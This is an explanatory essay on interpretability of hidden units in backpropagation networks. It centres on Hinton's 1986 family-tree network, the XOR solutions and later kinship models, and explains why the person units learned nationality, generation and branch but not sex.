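# Do hidden units in backpropagation networks learn interpretable representations, and when do they find partitions humans would not choose?

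## What a hidden unit is and what it means to interpret one

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Some units take in the input, some give the output, and hidden units lie in between. The training data specify what the input and output units should do in each case, but not what the hidden units should do, so the hidden units' behaviour comes entirely from learning. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train nearly all such networks today, calculates how to change the connections little by little until the outputs are right, and what the hidden units come to respond to is a by-product of this process.

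Researchers who examine a trained network sometimes find a hidden unit that responds to a concept they recognize. In one of the earliest examples, a 1986 network that completed statements about two family trees had a unit that separated the English people from the Italians. Other hidden units sort their inputs in ways nobody had thought of.

### Units, weights and error

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) set out the procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a letter to *Nature*. Each unit has an activity between 0 and 1. To compute it, the network multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds into this one by the weight on the connection, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The logistic function, *y* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts this total, *x*, into the unit's activity, *y*. A total of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, 5 gives 0.993 and −5 gives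 0.007, so a unit with large weights is close to an on-off switch.

The units stand in layers, and the network computes its output one layer at a time from the input upwards. The error is half the sum of (*y* − *d*)² over all output units and all training cases, where *d* is the desired activity. Backpropagation then works downwards from the output:

1. For an output unit, the error changes with the unit's activity at the rate *y* − *d*. Multiplying by *y*(1 − *y*), the slope of the logistic function, gives the rate at which the error changes with the unit's total input.
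2. Multiplying that rate by the activity at the lower end of a connection gives the effect of that connection's weight on the error.
3. A hidden unit has no desired activity. Its effect on the error is the sum, over all the units it feeds, of their rates from step 1 times the connecting weights. From there the same steps repeat, layer by layer.

Every weight then changes by a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The weights start small and random, because two hidden units with identical weights would always receive identical changes. The random starting point, or seed, considerably affects what the hidden units learn.

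No one specifies when a hidden unit should be on, so the learning procedure has to determine this. Rumelhart and colleagues write that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent."

Without hidden units, a network tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs, but some tasks require different outputs for similar inputs and the same output for dissimilar ones. The standard example is exclusive-or, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams discuss at length in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. The output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The input patterns 00 and 11 therefore need the same output even though they differ in both places, while 00 and 10 need different outputs even though they differ in only one. No set of weights directly connecting the inputs to an output unit can produce these outputs, but a hidden layer can recode the inputs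 so that dissimilar patterns become similar.

### A unit as a way of splitting things in two

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, distinguish two ways for a layer to code a set of items. In a local representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps code many items. Distributed codes are attractive because what a network learns about one item carries over to items with similar patterns. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and the pattern for gorillas overlaps with the pattern for chimpanzees, its answer about gorillas shifts too.

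An experimenter can easily build these similarities into the input, in which case the network hasn't learned them. Hinton (1986) avoided this in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* by giving each of the 24 people in his family-tree network a separate input unit, an encoding now called one-hot. No two people's inputs are more alike than any other two's, so any similarity between people in the hidden layer must have been learned.

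Hinton proposed listing the people for whom a hidden unit is active and treating the unit as a partition, a division of all the people into two groups. For example, a unit might be active for all the old people. Listing them avoids the question of whether the network really understands what "old" means. Philosophers' theories of content may have more to add about meaning, but the list is the same whichever theory is right. On this view, a good set of hidden units is one whose partitions help to express the regularities of the domain, and learning is a search through possible sets of partitions.

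There are 2²⁴ ways to assign the 24 people to two groups. Swapping the groups gives the same partition, and putting everyone in one group doesn't count, so 2²³ − 1 = 8,388,607 partitions remain. With a one-hot input, a hidden unit can represent any of them, because its total input for a given person is that person's weight plus the bias, and learning can set each person's weight separately. Hinton's network had six hidden units for coding the first person in each statement, and there are about 5 × 10³⁸ ways to pick six different partitions. English has names for only a few partitions, such as men and women, or the old and the rest. A network that picked partitions at random would almost never pick one of these. So if nameable partitions do appear, something in the task or the training produced them.

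Hinton admits in a footnote that a clean split is an idealisation. Units can take intermediate values, which makes some cases borderline. For example, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to copy eight one-hot inputs to eight outputs through only three hidden units. Three on-off units have exactly eight patterns, so a binary code would have been enough, and training often found one. In the run they print, however, four of the eight items leave some hidden unit at 0.5. The first hidden unit is on for three items, off for three and halfway for two, so anyone who wants a two-way partition has to decide where those two go. The resulting groups would also have no sensible name, since the eight items have no properties beyond being different from one another.

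There is also a practical limit, because nobody can list every sentence that a language model might receive, the way one can list 24 people. People therefore describe a unit in a large network from a sample of inputs, and the description may be wrong for inputs outside that sample.

### One function, two hidden layers

Exclusive-or has four possible inputs, which can be divided into two groups in only seven ways, few enough to list in full. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) maps the solutions for a network with two hidden units, one output unit and no direct connections from input to output. A single on-off unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, all but exclusive-or and its opposite, so three such units give 14³ = 2,744 combinations. Of these, 16 compute exclusive-or, and Bland gives working weights for each, using logistic units.

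In network A, one hidden unit computes 13 × first input + 13 × second input − 6 before applying the squashing function. This makes it an OR unit, which is on when at least one input is on. The other hidden unit computes 9 × first input + 9 × second input − 13, which makes it an AND unit, on only when both inputs are on. The output unit computes 14 × OR − 15 × AND − 6.

In network B, one hidden unit computes 11 × first − 12 × second − 7 and is on for "first only". Its partner swaps the weights and is on for "second only". The output unit multiplies each by 14, adds them and subtracts 6. Working through the arithmetic gives these activities:

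| Inputs on | A: OR unit | A: AND unit | A: output | B: "first only" unit | B: "second only" unit | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First only | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two output columns agree to two decimal places, but the networks' hidden units have no partition in common. A's two units separate "neither" and "both", respectively, from the other inputs, while B's separate "first only" and "second only". So behaviour alone does not determine the hidden code. All 16 of Bland's solutions reduce to these two pairs of partitions, eight to each, if we ignore the order of the hidden units and which side of a split counts as "on".

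Which pair a network learns depends on its starting weights. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psych 711 Homework 3* (2025) has students retrain an exclusive-or network from new weights and explain why it now solves the problem "in a rather different way". According to Bland's figures for on-off units, solutions like B fill twice as much of the space of possible weights as solutions like A, but training may not reach them twice as often. In cybertronai's *XOR*, an informal rerun, 25 of 30 random starts reached a solution, and a plotted run found the OR and AND pair.

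None of this is limited to tiny networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, and so draw a picture of a skull. An open-ended evolutionary search produced one network, and ordinary gradient descent trained the other to match it. Because the input is only a position, each hidden unit's full response can also be viewed as a picture. These pictures differed radically between the two networks, even though both drew the same skull. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that, in networks without the logistic squashing function, nearly arbitrary hidden codes, including one whose points trace out an elephant, can produce the same function.

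### Single units, directions and whole patterns

A layer can also carry a distinction that none of its units carries alone. In network A, neither hidden unit separates the cases where exactly one input is on from the rest, but the OR unit's activity minus the AND unit's is about 1 in those cases and about 0 otherwise. Such a weighted combination is a direction in the layer's activity, and A's output unit uses this one. Because the next layer can undo a rotation of the hidden code, a distinction the network uses need not line up with any one unit.

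The whole pattern of activity groups the inputs in yet another way. A's two units together sort the input patterns by how many inputs are on (none, one or two). "First only" and "second only" produce the same activity, so nothing later in the network could recover which of the two it was. B's patterns distinguish those two cases but barely distinguish "neither" from "both".

This is why a list of labels for single units can mislead. Hinton and colleagues made this point about networks that people wire by hand with one unit per concept. The builder feels sure of how such a network works, but if its behavior depends on the whole web of interactions, that understanding "can often be illusory".

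### Describing, using and choosing

Discussions of interpretability often treat three questions as one: whether people can describe what a unit responds to, whether the network uses that distinction, and whether people would have chosen it. The answers can differ for the same unit.

Description is the easiest sense of interpretability to define. A unit or direction is interpretable in this sense if people can correctly describe its responses in terms they already know. All four hidden units in the table meet this definition.

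A unit can pass this test even if the network doesn't use it. If network A had a third hidden unit that copied the first input, but its weight to the output was zero, we could describe the unit perfectly and it would have no effect on the output. Unused units also occur in practice. Rumelhart and colleagues often gave networks more hidden units than the task needed and found that some went unused.

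To find out whether the network uses a hidden unit as its label suggests, one has to change the unit's activity and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. When A's AND unit is held at 0, the output for "both" jumps from 0.001 to 0.9997 and the other three answers stay the same. The network now computes OR, as it should if the label is right. Weight decay takes less work and gives a hint about use. Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each weight change, so only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large, and a weight's final size was a sign of its usefulness.

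Even interventions can fail to single out one interpretation of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or, then tested every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that gave the right answers on their own, and each could be interpreted as an arrangement of logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average. They also looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects predicted by either of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

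Some of these extra readings come from Hinton's borderline cases. A unit with three or four activity levels can often be divided into "on" and "off" at more than one point, and each division gives a different gate. Spare capacity in toy networks probably also contributes, since networks that had to learn several functions at once allowed fewer readings. But when Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the network, every network had more than one circuit reading.

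Rumelhart and colleagues accidentally tested whether a network learns the hidden unit a person would choose. They drew their own solution to exclusive-or, with direct connections from input to output and one hidden unit that comes on when both inputs are on. Then they trained a network of the same shape. After 558 passes through the four cases, it had a hidden unit that came on when neither input was on. The unit is easy to describe and the network plainly uses it, but it differs from the one they drew.

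### Partitions that humans would not choose

"Would not choose" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, people could state the partition but do not use it. The "neither" unit is a mild case.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect symmetry. The input is a string of six binary digits, and the output should be on if the string reads the same in both directions. A person would compare the first digit with the last, the second with the fifth and the third with the fourth. The network has two hidden units. One takes the difference within each of those pairs and adds the three differences with weights in the ratio 4 : −1 : 2. The other does the same with the signs reversed. The sum is zero only for a symmetrical string, so only a symmetrical string leaves both units off. Each unit is on for 28 of the 64 possible strings. We can state the rule for those 28, but it is hard to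 imagine anyone sorting strings that way for any other purpose. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution and considered it more elegant than the one they had in mind.

People may also have no word for a partition. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that machines have concepts that people lack, and propose coining words for them. They compare these to terms like the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, which an English speaker can understand but needs a whole phrase to express.

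Describing a hidden unit with an existing word that nearly fits may do more harm than coining a new one. Hewitt and colleagues cite the "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from what people call sentiment.

The strongest meaning is that people cannot perceive the difference on which the partition depends. There is less evidence for partitions of this kind. The closest case Hewitt and colleagues discuss is the adversarial example, an input with a change that looks meaningless to people but drastically alters the network's answer. They expect that people will never be able to reason over such cases, but this is a forecast, and it concerns reasoning more than perception. The strongest meaning also cannot apply to a network like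 Hinton's, because anyone can look at a list of 24 names and see who falls on which side of a split, however odd. Partitions that people cannot perceive can only occur where the input has fine detail, as images and sounds do.

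## Hinton's family-tree network

Hinton wanted his network to learn on its own which people are alike, so he needed a subject with many regularities and an input that did not reveal them.

Hinton chose to train the network on family relationships. A person's sex usually goes with visible properties such as size and hairiness, so a network that received those properties could infer sex from them. The one-hot input removed all such cues, so the only thing the network could learn about Colin, for example, was who his relatives were.

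### Two families and 104 questions

Hinton drew two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and they have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur marries Margaret and Jennifer marries Charles, and neither couple has children. The Italian tree has the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. For example, Roberto corresponds to Christopher, Lucia to Victoria, and Alfonso to Colin.

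A statement about either tree has three terms, as in "Colin has-father James". The network receives the first two and has to produce the third, so each pairing of a person with a relationship works as a question. There are 12 relationships, and only some people have a relative of each kind:

| Relationships | People in the English tree who have one | Questions per tree |
|---|---|---|
| Father, mother | Arthur, Victoria, James, Jennifer, Colin, Charlotte | 12 |
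| Son, daughter | Christopher, Penelope, Andrew, Christine, Victoria, James | 12 |
| Husband, wife | The five wives have a husband, the five husbands a wife | 10 |
| Nephew, niece | Arthur, Margaret, Jennifer, Charles | 8 |
| Brother, sister | Victoria, Jennifer and Charlotte have a brother; Arthur, James and Colin have a sister | 6 |
| Uncle, aunt | Colin, Charlotte | 4 |

That makes 52 questions per tree and 104 in all, out of 24 × 12 = 288 possible pairings. The other 184, such as Colin's wife, have no answer, and Hinton left them out.

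The uncle and aunt questions have two answers each, and the output units for both should come on. Colin's uncles, for example, are Arthur and Charles, and his aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. Eight of the 104 questions are like this, so the same trees contain 112 separate facts, the number Hinton gives in a much later lecture, *Learning to predict the next word*.

### The layers

The network has 36 input units, 24 for the people and 12 for the relationships. The person inputs feed a group of six hidden units, and the relationship inputs feed a separate group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 hidden units. That layer feeds a final hidden layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person who could be the answer.

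Everything about the first person therefore has to pass through six units. That is too few for each of the 24 people to have their own unit, so the network has to code people as patterns. In the lecture, Hinton says he designed the layers by hand and put the narrow ones where they would force the network to learn interesting representations. But the narrow layer doesn't force it to learn partitions that have names, because six on-off units have 64 patterns, enough to assign each of the 24 people a different one arbitrarily.

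Each person has two separate codes in this network, one as the person in the question and another as the answer. Colin's code in the first group of six units has no built-in connection with his code in the last hidden layer. Hinton admits that this looks wasteful, but argues that a network often needs to retrieve facts about a person in one particular role, and separate codes make this easier. The separation is important to the later discussion of how the network represents sex.

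### Training and testing

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the questions and held back four. Training lasted 1,500 sweeps, each consisting of one pass through all 100 questions followed by a single change to every weight. The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3. Each change also included part of the previous one (half of it for the first 20 sweeps, 90% after that), which speeds up learning.

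Hinton made each weight decay by 0.2% per change so that the weights would be easier to interpret. Over 1,500 sweeps, this decay alone would shrink a weight to about 5% of its original size. The network didn't need decay to learn the task, since the error became negligible after 573 sweeps without it.

By the end of training, the network gave activities above 0.8 to the correct people and below 0.2 to everyone else on all 100 training questions. Hinton rightly did not find this particularly surprising. Layers of these sizes have 576 connecting weights, more than five for every question, so the network could have simply memorised the answers.

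The held-out questions are a better test. Hinton ran the whole procedure twice, from different random starting weights. He counted an answer as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. One network got all four questions right and the other got three. The correct answers stood out less sharply than on the training questions.

Memorising which answers go with which person would not have been enough to answer the test questions. No two people in these trees are related in more than one way, so if "Colin has-father James" is a test question, James is never the answer to a training question about Colin, while other people are. A procedure that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would therefore learn to avoid James, the correct answer.

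Luck is not a good explanation either. Someone who knew only that English people have English relatives, and that an aunt is a woman, would have six people to choose from on each question. The chance of getting at least seven out of eight right by guessing among them is about 1 in 41,000. But eight answers are too few to establish how reliable the network was. A network with an even chance of getting each question right would get at least seven right in about one of every 28 such tests.

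Other accounts of the test report better or worse results. Rumelhart and colleagues, who describe the same experiment, mention only the four correct answers. In the lecture, Hinton recalls testing the network several times and getting two or three right out of four, and the slides for it, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, give a figure of about three-quarters. He may have been thinking of other runs or misremembering. The 1986 paper is the best source for the original results.

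We also can't tell from a good test score how the network got it. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the family-tree data, *Kinship* (Hinton, 1986), reports that Quinlan repeated the experiment 20 times with FOIL, a program that learns explicit logical rules, and got 78 of 80 test answers right. A rule might be that if *y* is the mother of *x* and *z* is the husband of *y*, then *z* is the father of *x*. FOIL has no hidden units. We have to look at the weights of Hinton's network to find out whether it had learned features of people.

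### What the person units encode

A hidden unit is fairly easy to interpret when the input is one-hot, because each person affects the unit through a single weight. Hinton printed all 24 weights for each of the six person units as rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with larger rectangles for weights of larger magnitude. The English people are in the top row, and their Italian counterparts are directly below.

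Unit 1 separates the English from the Italians. In the lecture, Hinton points out that its weights from the English people are all positive and those from the Italians are all negative. The training questions don't include nationality, but nobody in one tree has a relative in the other, so knowing the first person's nationality halves the possible answers to every question.

Unit 2 encodes a person's generation. It has large positive weights from the eight grandparents, large negative weights from the four grandchildren, and weights near zero from the 12 people in between. Its activity is therefore high for grandparents, low for grandchildren and intermediate for the middle generation. This divides people into three groups rather than two, and rounding the activities to on and off would merge the middle generation with one of the others. The three levels also follow the order of the generations,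 so moving up a generation always raises the activity.

Unit 6 marks the branch of the family, which Colin would call his mother's side or his father's side. In the lecture, Hinton lists the English people with negative weights as Andrew, Christine, James, Jennifer and Charles. They are exactly the people on the right-hand side of the tree. Colin and Charlotte aren't on the list, and they are awkward cases for any such division, since they descend from both sides. (Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, calls this unit 4 instead of unit 6, but describes it in the same way.)

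Most units other than unit 1 respond in almost the same way to an English person and their Italian counterpart, so the network can store much of what the two trees have in common only once. A weight change that improves the answer for Victoria's father also tends to improve the answer for Lucia's father.

Hinton compares this with the way scientists choose their terms. Chemists group substances that look different as acids, salts or bases because those groups allow them to state general laws. Generation is useful to the network for a similar reason, because the rule "the father is one generation up" holds for everyone who has a father in the trees. Hinton acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory that consisted of a great many statistical laws and needed heavy computation to work out its predictions.

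Hinton does not label units 3, 4 and 5. His only comments that apply to them are that none of the six person units encodes sex and that most of the six ignore nationality. The usual summary, that the hidden units learned nationality, generation and branch, therefore covers only three of the six.

Some of the rest may be near-copies. Hinton notes that weight decay sometimes makes two units develop very similar weights, each half as large as a single unit's would be. They can't all be redundant, however, unless the labelled units carry finer differences than their labels suggest. Nationality, generation and branch put each tree's 12 people into five groups. These are the English ones:

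| Generation | Christopher's side | Andrew's side |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Christopher, Penelope | Andrew, Christine |
| Middle | Arthur, Margaret, Victoria | James, Jennifer, Charles |
| Youngest | Colin, Charlotte | Colin, Charlotte |

If we know a person's group and the relationship, we can answer 48 of the tree's 52 questions. For example, the answer to any "father" question about someone in Arthur's group is Christopher. The four exceptions all concern marriage. Margaret and Victoria are in the same group, but Margaret's husband is Arthur and Victoria's is James. James and Charles are also in the same group but have different wives.

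To answer these questions, the network needs a further distinction that separates Victoria from Margaret and James from Charles. It could separate the parents of Colin and Charlotte from their aunts and uncles, or the people born into a branch from those who married into it. Many splits with no simple description would also work.

### Why no person unit encodes sex

None of the six person units encodes sex, although most people asked to sort these 24 names would think of it very early. Hinton calls this "initially surprising" and explains it by the relationship words. Each of the 12 words determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman whether the question is about Colin or Charlotte), so the sex of the person in the question is redundant.

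He says only that this is "probably" the reason, but the trees are strong evidence for it. Christopher and Penelope, for example, have the same son and daughter, so the network has to produce the same children for both. It also has to produce Christopher's wife and Penelope's husband, but it is never asked for Penelope's wife. It could therefore give the couple exactly the same code and still answer everything correctly. The same goes for Colin and Charlotte, who have the same parents, uncles and aunts.

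Sex would not help with the four difficult marriage questions either. Margaret and Victoria are both women, and James and Charles are both men. So once nationality, generation, branch and relationship are known, the sex of the first person adds no information about the answer to any of the 104 questions.

Hinton predicted that a word like "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to encode sex. "Spouse" doesn't fix the sex of the answer, so the network would have to infer it from the sex of the first person. If one word replaced "husband" and "wife", nationality, generation and branch would no longer be enough to identify the spouse of any of the ten married people in a tree. Christopher and Penelope, for instance, would need different codes because each is the other's spouse. Adding sex would be enough to identify the spouse in six of the ten cases. Hinton reports no network trained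 with such a word.

The network does represent sex elsewhere, as a property of the answer that depends on the relationship word. One of the six *relationship* units is entirely devoted to predicting the sex of the answer. It separates the 12 words into two groups, with father, husband, son, uncle, brother and nephew in one and mother, wife, daughter, aunt, sister and niece in the other. The later layers must preserve this distinction in some form, or the network could not tell Colin's father from his mother.

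The person units did not learn gender, although a common retelling says they learned it along with nationality and generation. The network left out a distinction that people find obvious, because it was useless for this set of questions. The retelling hides this, the most interesting part of the result. Hinton's later accounts do not include gender. His 1989 survey lists age, nationality and branch, and the lecture slides list nationality, generation and branch. Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, gives the same three. The error probably comes from mixing up the two groups of six units, or from assuming that a network that had discovered generation must also have discovered sex.

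### From Colin to his aunts

Features of the first person are only useful if later layers can combine them with features of the relationship. Hinton calls the steps that do this micro-inferences. For example, a central unit might come on when the first person is old and the relationship is between people of the same age, such as has-husband in these conventional families. The unit can then help turn on "old" in the code for the answer.

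A unit like this is more useful than one that stores a single fact, because it helps with many statements. It also generalizes to new people. If the network had learned from other facts that a new person, Jane, was old, it would lean towards old people when asked for her husband, without any training on that question. The 1989 survey gives two more examples: the father of a middle-aged person is old, and the father of an Italian is Italian.

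Hinton printed the activity of every unit for the question "Colin has-aunt", though he did not trace the features through the layers. They could narrow the answer like this:

1. Colin is English, and so are all his relatives. This reduces the 24 candidates to 12.
2. Colin belongs to the youngest generation and an aunt is one generation up, which leaves the six people in the middle generation: Arthur, Margaret, Victoria, James, Jennifer and Charles.
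3. An aunt is a woman, so only Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer remain.
4. Victoria is Colin's mother. The first three steps would be identical for "has-mother", so the code for "has-aunt" must differ from it in some way that excludes Victoria. That leaves Margaret and Jennifer, the two correct answers.

The last step has to separate Victoria from the two other women of her generation. The marriage questions needed the same kind of distinction, but here it applies to the answer. Nationality, generation and sex can't make it, and neither can branch, since the other two women are aunts on opposite sides of the family. Branch matters more for a question like "Arthur has-father", where Christopher and Andrew are both English men of the oldest generation and only Arthur's branch identifies Christopher as the answer.

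All the features reach the network's central layer together, so the network doesn't cross off names one step at a time. Each central unit adds up what it receives, and the output units for Margaret and Jennifer should get the most support. Hinton printed the weights into the person and relationship units but not those into the central layer, so it is unclear how the 12 central units divide up this work. The micro-inferences are a plausible account of what happens there, but he did not check it unit by unit.

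Hinton noticed that in all four test cases he printed, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other tree. This supports the view that the two trees share most of their code and that nationality is represented mainly by one unit. When the answer is James, almost every signal that activates James also activates Marco, so the nationality signal has to suppress Marco. If the network had stored two separate lists of facts, there would be no obvious reason for Marco to be more active than any other Italian.

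### How far the result goes

The printed weights come from one trained network. Rumelhart and colleagues, describing the same weights, write that the network generalised correctly to all four held-out questions, so it was probably the more successful of the two runs. Neither paper describes the person units of the other run. That network may also have had a nationality unit and a generation unit, or it may have spread those distinctions over several units and answered nearly as well. Different starting weights can lead to different hidden codes even for exclusive-or, and the codes in this network could vary far more.

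Hinton also made several choices that favoured an interpretable result. He used narrow layers, added weight decay to aid interpretation, and tried several learning procedures and training settings before choosing the ones he reports. These choices were legitimate, since he wanted to show that there was at least one way to learn such features and said explicitly that his architecture might not be the best or the only one. But the experiment doesn't show how often backpropagation produces units like these without such choices.

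Reports of the network's training time also differ. The *Kinship* page gives it as 500 sweeps, which matches neither of Hinton's figures. When Blank rebuilt the network, it needed closer to 15,000 sweeps than 1,500.

The labels come from inspecting the weights. Nationality, generation and branch are easy to describe, and the size of the weights after decay is good evidence that the units did something useful. Hinton reports no direct test of the labels, such as holding unit 1 at its "Italian" level while asking the network for Colin's father and checking whether the answer changes from James to Marco.

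## Other kinship networks and when gender appears

If Hinton's explanation is right, a network needs to encode a person's sex only when its answers depend on it. The cleanest test would be to add "spouse" to his 12 relationship words and change nothing else. Researchers who later trained networks on kinship changed the questions, layers and training all at once, so their results are harder to compare with his. But some of their networks had to answer questions that depend on a person's sex, which makes a rough test possible.

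Sex is redundant in every one of the original questions, but it becomes necessary when the questions are reversed, so that the network receives two people and has to produce the relationship between them. The 12 relationship words form six pairs that differ only in sex, such as father and mother, or uncle and aunt. Given Colin and James, a network with no information about James's sex could work out that he is Colin's parent, but would have to guess between "father" and "mother". It would have to make a similar guess for each of the 112 facts in the two trees.

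### A network that had to answer questions about gender

In *Mechanisms of Temporal Integration and Knowledge Representation with Simple Recurrent Networks*, Allen (1991) included the reversed question in his training data. A simple recurrent network reads a question one word at a time. At each step the hidden layer receives the new word and its own earlier activity, so by the end its activity can depend on the whole question.

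The network learned about two families of 12 people with the same structure. Allen used labels like "mA2" for a male in family A, but the inputs were one-hot, so the "m" told the network nothing. There were eight relationship words, without the aunts, uncles, nephews and nieces. The training data included:

- 80 questions asking who someone's mother, husband or other relative is
- 40 questions asking how two people are related
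- 46 questions about relative age
- 24 questions asking for a person's gender
- 410 statements to judge, half of them true and half false

The network needed gender for more than the 24 questions about it. To identify one person as another's mother, it had to use the first person's gender. It also correctly rejected "fA2 is the husband of mA2", although "mA2 is the husband of fA2" is true. In a second stage of training, Allen added indirect descriptions, such as "father of fA3" for mA2, which brought the total to 4,391 questions.

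When Allen compared the average activity of the 80 hidden units for males and females, unit 26 seemed to code gender. The relationship words differed from one another in the same units as the people did. Generation also affected the code. The hidden activity for one man, mA0, correlated most strongly with that for others of his generation, and least with that for men of lower generations and women of the other family.

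This fits the redundancy explanation, but it is a weak test, because any network that answers the gender questions must represent gender somehow in its hidden layer. The task did not require a single unit for gender, and a layer of 80 units could easily have spread the distinction across many of them, so unit 26 is mildly surprising. However, the label comes from one network's average activity, and Allen writes only that the figure "suggests" it. He did not change unit 26 to see whether the answers changed.

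He did check whether training was responsible for the similarities he found. A recurrent network adds up its inputs as it goes, so sentences that share words might produce similar hidden activity even without any learning. Allen took the statement that mA2 is the husband of fA2 and ranked all 1,576 true statements by how closely their hidden activity matched it. He then averaged the ranks of statements with the same meaning, in four basic wordings, and repeated the exercise after scrambling the weights within each layer. A lower rank means a closer match:

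| Basic wording | Average rank, trained weights | Average rank, scrambled weights |
|---|---|---|
| mA2 husband-of fA2 | 191.7 | 460.3 |
| husband-of fA2 mA2 | 160.8 | 539.3 |
| fA2 wife-of mA2 | 731.6 | 1,065.9 |
| wife-of mA2 fA2 | 592.0 | 357.7 |

A random ordering would give an average rank of about 788. Training brought the first three wordings closer to the target, but the third still ranked near the middle, and the scrambled network did better on the fourth. Allen accepts that the effect is "not overwhelming".

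His other control gave a clearer result. He trained networks on a smaller family of eight and gave them two different input words for the same question, "how are these people related?" Across five runs, the hidden activity for the two words had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.15 in five untrained networks. The inputs made these two words no more alike than other words, so the similarity must have come from training. This supports the general claim that words used in the same way come to have similar codes, but it doesn't show whether unit 26 codes gender.

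### Hinton's task from ten random starts

The labels in the original family-tree network also came from a single run. In 2026, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, an informal code project, repeated the task from ten random starting points using the original layer sizes. Six runs learned all 96 training questions, and the other four stalled between 30% and 90%. The average score on the four held-out questions was 1.9, and no run got more than three right.

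The project describes this as a faithful match for the original result, but misstates that result as two out of four. Hinton's two networks got four and three right, and he marked their answers more strictly than cybertronai, which only required the most active output unit to be a correct one. On these figures, the rerun generalised worse than the original.

The two experiments differ in several other ways. The hidden units in the rerun use tanh, which is similar to the logistic function but ranges from −1 to 1. The outputs are probabilities that sum to 1 across the 24 people, and a different error measure, cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving the correct people too little probability. The rerun has no weight decay. The tree also differs slightly, as Margaret is now the daughter of Andrew and Christine, and she and Arthur are the parents of Colin and Charlotte. As a result, two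 of the four held-out questions in the project's featured run (Gina's mother and James's niece) have no answer in the original trees.

That run got three of its four questions right. For Gina's mother it gave Maria instead of Francesca. Both are Italian women of the oldest generation, so its answer had the right nationality, generation and sex but came from the wrong branch of the family.

The six person units in this run carry the familiar distinctions, but not one per unit:

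| Distinction | Units that carry it (numbered from 0) |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 0, 1 and 4 |
| Generation | 2 and 3, in opposite directions |
| Branch of the family | 1, 4 and 5 |

Units 1 and 4 therefore mix nationality with branch. The branch units take a third level for James, Charles and their Italian counterparts, which marks them as people who married into the family. The distinctions are easier to see in the layer as a whole. The direction in which the people's codes vary most separates the English from the Italians, and the next separates the generations. Together these two account for about 64% of the variation.

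Nationality, generation and branch appeared again under quite different training, but the neat nationality unit didn't. The missing weight decay and the seed may each be partly responsible. cybertronai examined the person codes for nationality, generation and branch, but not for sex. The relationship words are the original 12, so sex should be just as redundant here as it was in 1986. Checking for sex in the codes from all the successful runs would be an easy test of the explanation.

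### One code for both roles

The original network gave each person two codes, one for questions and one for answers. This is partly why it could leave sex out of the question code. Paccanaro and Hinton used the same family trees in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* but gave each person only one code.

Linear relational embedding represents each person as a vector (a short list of numbers) and each relationship as a square matrix. Multiplying the "has father" matrix by Colin's vector should give a vector close to James's. Training adjusts all the vectors and matrices together in small steps that improve the answers.

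The obvious approach would be to minimise the squared distance ‖*Ra* − *b*‖², where *a* is the first person, *R* the relationship and *b* the answer. But this almost always shrinks every vector and matrix to zero, since the distances are then zero as well. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore begin by maximising the probability of the right answer:

P(*b*) = exp(−‖*Ra* − *b*‖²) / Σ exp(−‖*Ra* − *v*‖²)

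The sum runs over the vectors *v* of all the people, so the denominator pushes *Ra* away from the wrong people's vectors. The denominator's exponent falls gradually from 1 towards 0 during training. By the end, the method is mostly minimising the distance, but the vectors are already far enough apart not to collapse.

This method worked much better than the 1986 network. It could generally complete all 112 facts even when Paccanaro and Hinton left 28 of them out of training. However, the test counted whichever person was nearest to *Ra* as the answer, so the method did not have to find both of Colin's aunts.

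In the printed solution, each person is represented by three numbers, and the third is almost a nationality feature. Its alignment with a single number means little, because rotating all the vectors together and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same answers. The more robust finding is that a plane separates the English vectors from the Italian ones, which remains true after any rotation.

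Christopher and Penelope could have shared a code in the original person units, but here they need different vectors, because the result for "Arthur's father" must be close to Christopher's vector and the result for "Arthur's mother" must be close to Penelope's. Colin and Charlotte need different vectors for the same reason. Paccanaro and Hinton describe "has mother" as a relationship that leads to someone who is one generation older and female. The vectors must therefore contain enough information to tell men from women. They need not have a single gender direction, since each man's vector could differ from his wife's or sister's in a different direction, and Paccanaro and Hinton do not report whether there was one.

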